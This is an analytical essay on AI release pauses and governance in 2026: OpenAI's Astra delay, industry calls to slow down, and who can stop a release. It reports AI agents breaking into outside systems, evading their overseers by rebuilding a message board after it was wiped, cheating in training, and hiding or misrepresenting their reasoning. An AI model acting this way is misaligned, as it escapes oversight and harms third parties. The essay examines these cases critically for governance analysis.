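OpenAI's August decision was easier to check than Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview because OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold before Astra existed and had said what it would do if a model reached it. It announced the problem the day after its staff reached their conclusion. Critics could then argue about whether OpenAI had halted enough of the work, whereas in April they could only argue about whether Anthropic's managers had judged well.

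The rule, however, left OpenAI to judge whether Astra had reached the threshold, which work could continue and when the safeguards were good enough. On 18 August the company also said it would revise the framework. It had good reasons to, since most of the document dated from 2023 and the Hugging Face attack had shown how much harm a model could do before release. In the meantime, OpenAI had added requirements rather than removing them. But Anthropic's policy change in February showed that a company can also revise its rules to give itself more freedom.

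OpenAI relied more on judgment when it paused training in July and when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The rules on behaviour that it adopted after the trouble with GPT-4o set no numerical limit. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), but outsiders could not tell how far short the model had fallen. Both decisions nevertheless dealt with dangers that a threshold for hacking ability would have missed. A model that ignores its instructions can be dangerous even if it is no better at hacking than the last one.

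### What the delay cost

OpenAI never published Astra's original release date. A spokesperson said only that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The delay was probably about six weeks at most, because the release came 44 days after the attack was disclosed.

Investigating the attack probably also cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing, experts told Fortune. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It warned customers that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones that had nothing to do with hacking. It restricted access to Astra's best hacking abilities even though it regarded sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

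OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out during these weeks, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and a restricted Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its competitors.

Yet there is little sign that OpenAI lost business. In Ramp's figures, the share of American businesses paying OpenAI did not fall in August, and Anthropic's growth slowed. When Astra came out, OpenAI said it was better than Anthropic's most advanced models and priced it the same as Fable 5.1. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but such promises are easy to make, and Ramp's October figures show no large move away from OpenAI.

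This counts against the claim that a company which waits alone simply loses the market to its competitors. It does not show that a company could safely wait six months. OpenAI's customers had only recently received GPT-5.6, and Astra was strong enough to make up for a late start. In the two-company game, a delay this short probably reduces the waiting company's payoff by much less than in the illustrative figures.

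The argument from competition also applies less well to OpenAI's reason for pausing. The company paused training in July largely to stop its own agents from breaking into other people's systems, and no rival's release could undo that benefit.

### How others read the pause

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who had compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic in 2023, thought the pause was a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that pacing meant laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they had to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On this view, four weeks could be enough for one model and far too short for another.

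Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also thought more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to pause, because it needed to keep employees its rivals would gladly hire. He expected the length of future pauses to depend partly on market pressure.

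The July pause is also weaker evidence of sincerity because a company that has just lost control of its agents needs to repair its systems, whatever it thinks about safety in general. Forlini pointed out in August that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the attack, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the repairs were adequate. Some sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to attract investors and publicity. Jackson thinks this is unlikely for GPT-6.1 Astra, because investors showed signs of responding badly to talk of safety problems.

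On 14 August, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Less than three weeks later, it had paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI's example may have made this easier, but Anthropic had its own reason to pause because its models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

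The White House responded calmly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, according to an official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. This went more smoothly than the government's intervention over GPT-5.6 in June, but there is no report that officials treated OpenAI more leniently in return.

### From one company's pause to a shared slowdown

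A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A copy of the list of signatories made on 28 July, the day of publication, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

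The request was for the ability to slow down later, so people who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could easily sign it, and a company could support it without delaying any product. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that developers should start building ways to coordinate their pace across laboratories and countries.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further, writing in an essay that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

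They did not all promise the same thing.

| Who | What he offered | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A commitment on outside evaluators | A joint slowdown, for which he wanted the US government to waive competition law |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | To match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators | Coordination between laboratories |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Public support: "Dario is right" | Any actual change of pace |

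*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports the commitment on outside evaluators and the request for a waiver. Each company could admit evaluators without its rivals' help, but slowing down was a greater sacrifice and depended on others. The Business Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development* that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

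After the exchange, OpenAI slowed the work it thought most dangerous but continued to sell new products. It released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, ten days later. By the end of the month it had launched always-on agents called Dots that ran on GPT-6 Astra, but it had also paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Competition law and China

American competition law makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together than alone. An article in Lawfare considers a scheme in which a company that finds a dangerous capability stops work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, because the main competition law applies to agreements between companies. A formal agreement is much riskier, because the companies would be promising one another to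 supply less.

For developers who would wait if they were confident that their rivals would too, an enforceable agreement is the best way to get that confidence, but it is also the arrangement most likely to break the law. A government waiver could remove the legal risk in the United States. Constantin adds that the companies had nobody in Europe to ask for one.

China is a harder problem, because an American waiver cannot bind Chinese developers. Kimi K3 came out the day before employees published "Pacing the Frontier". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that the American companies' real motive was to keep dominating the market. It correctly pointed out that they were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. However, a company can do all of these things and still worry about safety.

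President Trump objected for the opposite reason. In late September he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said that America was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. The companies' proposal therefore faced suspicion in Washington that it would give up America's lead, even though people in Beijing suspected it would preserve that lead.

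## The unreleased models of late 2026, and who should decide

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Axios. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

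They worried mainly about control. More capable models get better at cheating to earn high scores in training, and the most advanced internal ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Anthropic had dealt with the hacking risk from Mythos Preview by blocking dangerous requests, but that helps much less if the danger comes from the model itself.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Two dozen anonymous sources cannot represent thousands of employees, but Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models six days later, so its managers evidently shared some of the concern.

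### Why keeping a model inside is not enough

Anthropic's spokesperson was repeating a conclusion from the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report finds that a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. Staff use the newest models to write the company's software and run its experiments, which can give a model access to systems that customers never reach.

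A model can also do harm outside the company before anyone releases it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so withholding that model from customers would not have prevented the break-in. Anthropic found the incident only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of the relevant records.

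OpenAI was also slow to understand what its models were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. Its engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until July, according to a United Nations panel cited in *Who Can Say No?*. The agents built a new message board within days of OpenAI wiping the one they had been using.

Withholding a model also does not remove the risk of theft, and may even make the model more attractive to thieves, because they could not buy anything similar. RAND's view that companies cannot yet protect a model against the most capable governments applies to unreleased models too.

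A withheld model also gives its owner an advantage. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The commercial advantage could be larger. Mowshowitz found in the plans Anthropic published before selling shares that the company's core strategy is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

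If an internal model made a company's research 50% faster, the company would do in six months what used to take nine. By withholding the model, the company would give up sales but gain a three-month lead over rivals without a similar model. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to withhold a model as well as to release it. A rule that puts safety before sales would not stop a company from keeping a dangerous model for its own research.

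Some people who spoke to Axios wanted the best models to stay inside the leading companies, which would sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics. This would make misuse by customers less likely, but it would leave all the internal risks in place and give the companies more power.

### Whether a company should choose

Under that arrangement, a few executives would decide who benefits from the most powerful AI, and the public could not vote them out. Anthropic had already made such a choice when it picked the partners for Project Glasswing. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) calls one form of the problem "authority without consequence". A developer usually knows its model best, but it does not know the circumstances of every organisation that uses the model or bear all the consequences.

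This objection holds even if the company has good intentions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), described an "echo chamber" in Silicon Valley whose members really think they are working for the good of humanity. They may be right, but people outside the company cannot overrule them if they are wrong.

The usual reply is that somebody has to decide, and American law does not assign the decision to a public body. A company that releases a model to everyone has still made a private choice, and has exposed people to risks they never accepted. Wang agrees that developers should have strong authority over whether a dangerous ability becomes available, because they see the danger first. But he thinks the organisation using a model should decide on particular actions, such as changing a live computer system. This division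 is sensible for ordinary business, but it does not help with a model that could assist in making a biological weapon, since a customer cannot accept that risk on behalf of everyone else.

The reply justifies a company in making the decision for now, but not in making it unchecked. It is weaker coming from any company that has lobbied to prevent laws on the question. A government's decision isn't legitimate just because a government made it, either. In June, American officials suspended Fable 5 without publishing a standard or offering an appeal. Whoever decides, the people affected need to know the reasons, and somebody independent needs the power to overrule a bad decision.

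### Who can stop a release

Several bodies have some influence over releases, but few can block one.

| Body | Can it block a release? | Has it publicly done so? | What can investors do about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly in most cases, by replacing directors | No reported case | Sue to enforce the trust's terms, but only with a very large shareholding |
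| Anthropic's board | Yes, by overruling the chief executive | No reported case | Very little, because the trust and the founders choose the directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, even if a model meets the company's own standards | No reported case | Press for a change to OpenAI's agreement with California |
| METR | No | No | Use its findings when they question management |
| CAISI | No, though its parent department can use export controls | The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Lobby the government |
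| California's attorney general | No, but can seek fines | No | Lobby for changes to the law |
| New York's regulators | No, but will be able to seek fines | No, because the law starts in 2027 | Lobby for changes to the law |
| The European Commission | Yes, within the European Union | No reported case | Lobby, or urge the company to challenge the decision in court |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer who approve each Risk Report normally have the final say (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). A board committee helps oversee safety. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board over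 a release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public, so the company created the trust. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, which gives it great influence over several years. It has little influence over a launch planned for next week, because it would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. The trust has a direct say only when a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument from competition.

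In October the trust did not even have its majority on the board, because one of its four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The forum writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. Until the trust filled the seat, he could have settled an even split over one of his own decisions in his favor.

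The trustees also depend on others for technical advice. The trust includes a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a clearer power to stop releases. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee is part of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI's business. In 2025 that business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a public purpose.

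The committee's independence is harder to judge. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but there is no report that the committee ordered it to.

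METR's influence depends on what it can see and publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' still limited abilities, and did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to rule out harmful aims with confidence. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

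Anthropic gave METR much more access for two reviews in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This disagreement could matter a great deal because Anthropic's promises to delay models also depend on how far the models can automate AI research.

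According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its overall conclusions and say that evidence was missing. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn, even when a reviewer has good access.

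METR can also inform people who do have power. In September, its president told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about how AI systems had behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

CAISI can test models but cannot block them. Because the review under the June executive order is voluntary, the American government can stop a release only by using a law designed for something else, as it did with Fable 5.

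California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers more than releases. But the attorney general can seek only $1 million for each violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The state was able to negotiate a stronger safeguard with OpenAI because the company didn't want the attorney general to object to its restructuring.

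New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on disclosure, incident reports and fines. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this rule.

The European Commission has the strongest formal power. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue pace. That is enough to influence a release in Europe, but the Commission cannot stop a company from using an unreleased model for research in California.

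### What investors can do

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but buyers gained very little control. Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot elect a director whom most of the founders agree to oppose.

The founders and staff also have some power over the trust. When the trust appoints one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees own shares and so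 benefit from successful launches, but they are also among those most alarmed by the unreleased models, so their vote is hard to predict.

Outside investors seem to have lost influence over Anthropic's trust when the company went public. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called it opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's rules.

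Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later. Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, that could require shares worth up to $150 billion, so an investor who thought the trust had failed to restrain the company would have little chance of suing.

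Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but does not require them to do so. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Kreps expected the real test to come when that benefit became costly.

Investors can still sell their shares, and if that lowered the price, it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reward staff with shares. The Irish Times article *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

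Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should ask how the company would pay for a 90-day delay. Anthropic could afford one. If it lost $150 million a week, roughly what Fable 5 was earning, the delay would cost about $1.9 billion, or 1.5% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has available. Repeated delays would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power and needs its revenue to keep growing.

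OpenAI's investors have even less formal power over its directors. The foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove the whole board. But one expert told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if this structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### A named person, a power to stop and two clocks

The main gap in these arrangements is that companies build the models and decide on releases, while independent evaluators can only warn. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), by Rikard Rosenbacke and three colleagues, proposes three measures to fill this gap. The researchers found no laboratory that had described who outside it could stop anything, and they ask companies to begin by publishing information about their own arrangements.

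The first measure is to name the person responsible for each important decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. It would publish a summary but keep the objectors' names confidential. This might have helped OpenAI in 2025, when staff doubts about GPT-4o's sycophancy apparently never reached the formal review. Naming the decision-maker would add little by itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic already give their chief executives the final decision in most cases. Requiring the decision-maker to answer objections in writing before a launch would be more useful.

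The researchers also want an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee. Participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could block very large training runs, the release of models above a certain level of ability, and the use of agents outside a sealed environment. Training and the use of agents can cause harm before a release, so this power covers much of what a release rule would miss. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access, but not the power to stop anything.

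This is the strongest part of the proposal and the hardest to achieve. A company could withdraw from the contract when a stop became expensive, and supervisors would still depend on the company for information. The suspension of Fable 5 also showed how disruptive a power to stop can be when nobody has agreed on what evidence is required, how long a stop can last or how to appeal. *Who Can Say No?* lists these rules as necessary but leaves the details for later.

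Finally, each company would publish how long it took to build a model, how long independent reviewers took to complete a set of checks agreed in advance, and which checks had to be complete before its next important step. This could help outsiders see when checking was falling behind. For example, METR's reviews covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but came out 97 and 113 days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 after 48 days, so customers were using a newer model before they could read the outside reviews of the earlier ones. These dates do not show how long METR spent on the work, and a quick review can be better than a slow one.

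The supporting evidence is limited. The researchers collected fifty older mechanisms, including referees, product recalls and bank supervision, and found that almost all had begun as a single rule. They chose the examples themselves, and none involved a system that could recognise a test and plan around it. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. They expect customers to prefer companies that can show who checked a model, but there is little sign in Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales that buyers reward this kind of care.

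Publishing a name and two numbers takes little effort, so it would reveal little about a company's sincerity. The researchers expect many laboratories to publish fluent answers that nobody can check. They would therefore accept an answer only if it included a name, a date, a number, and either a stop that somebody had used or tested or an admission that nobody had. Based on the public record, OpenAI could name a committee with the power to stop a release, but it would probably have to admit that nobody has used or tested that power.

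The power to stop would take effect only after an agreed number of laboratories had signed up, to protect those that sign up first. That would make it easier for rivals to wait together, but it would not help with open-weight models, because there is no single company in which to place a supervisor.
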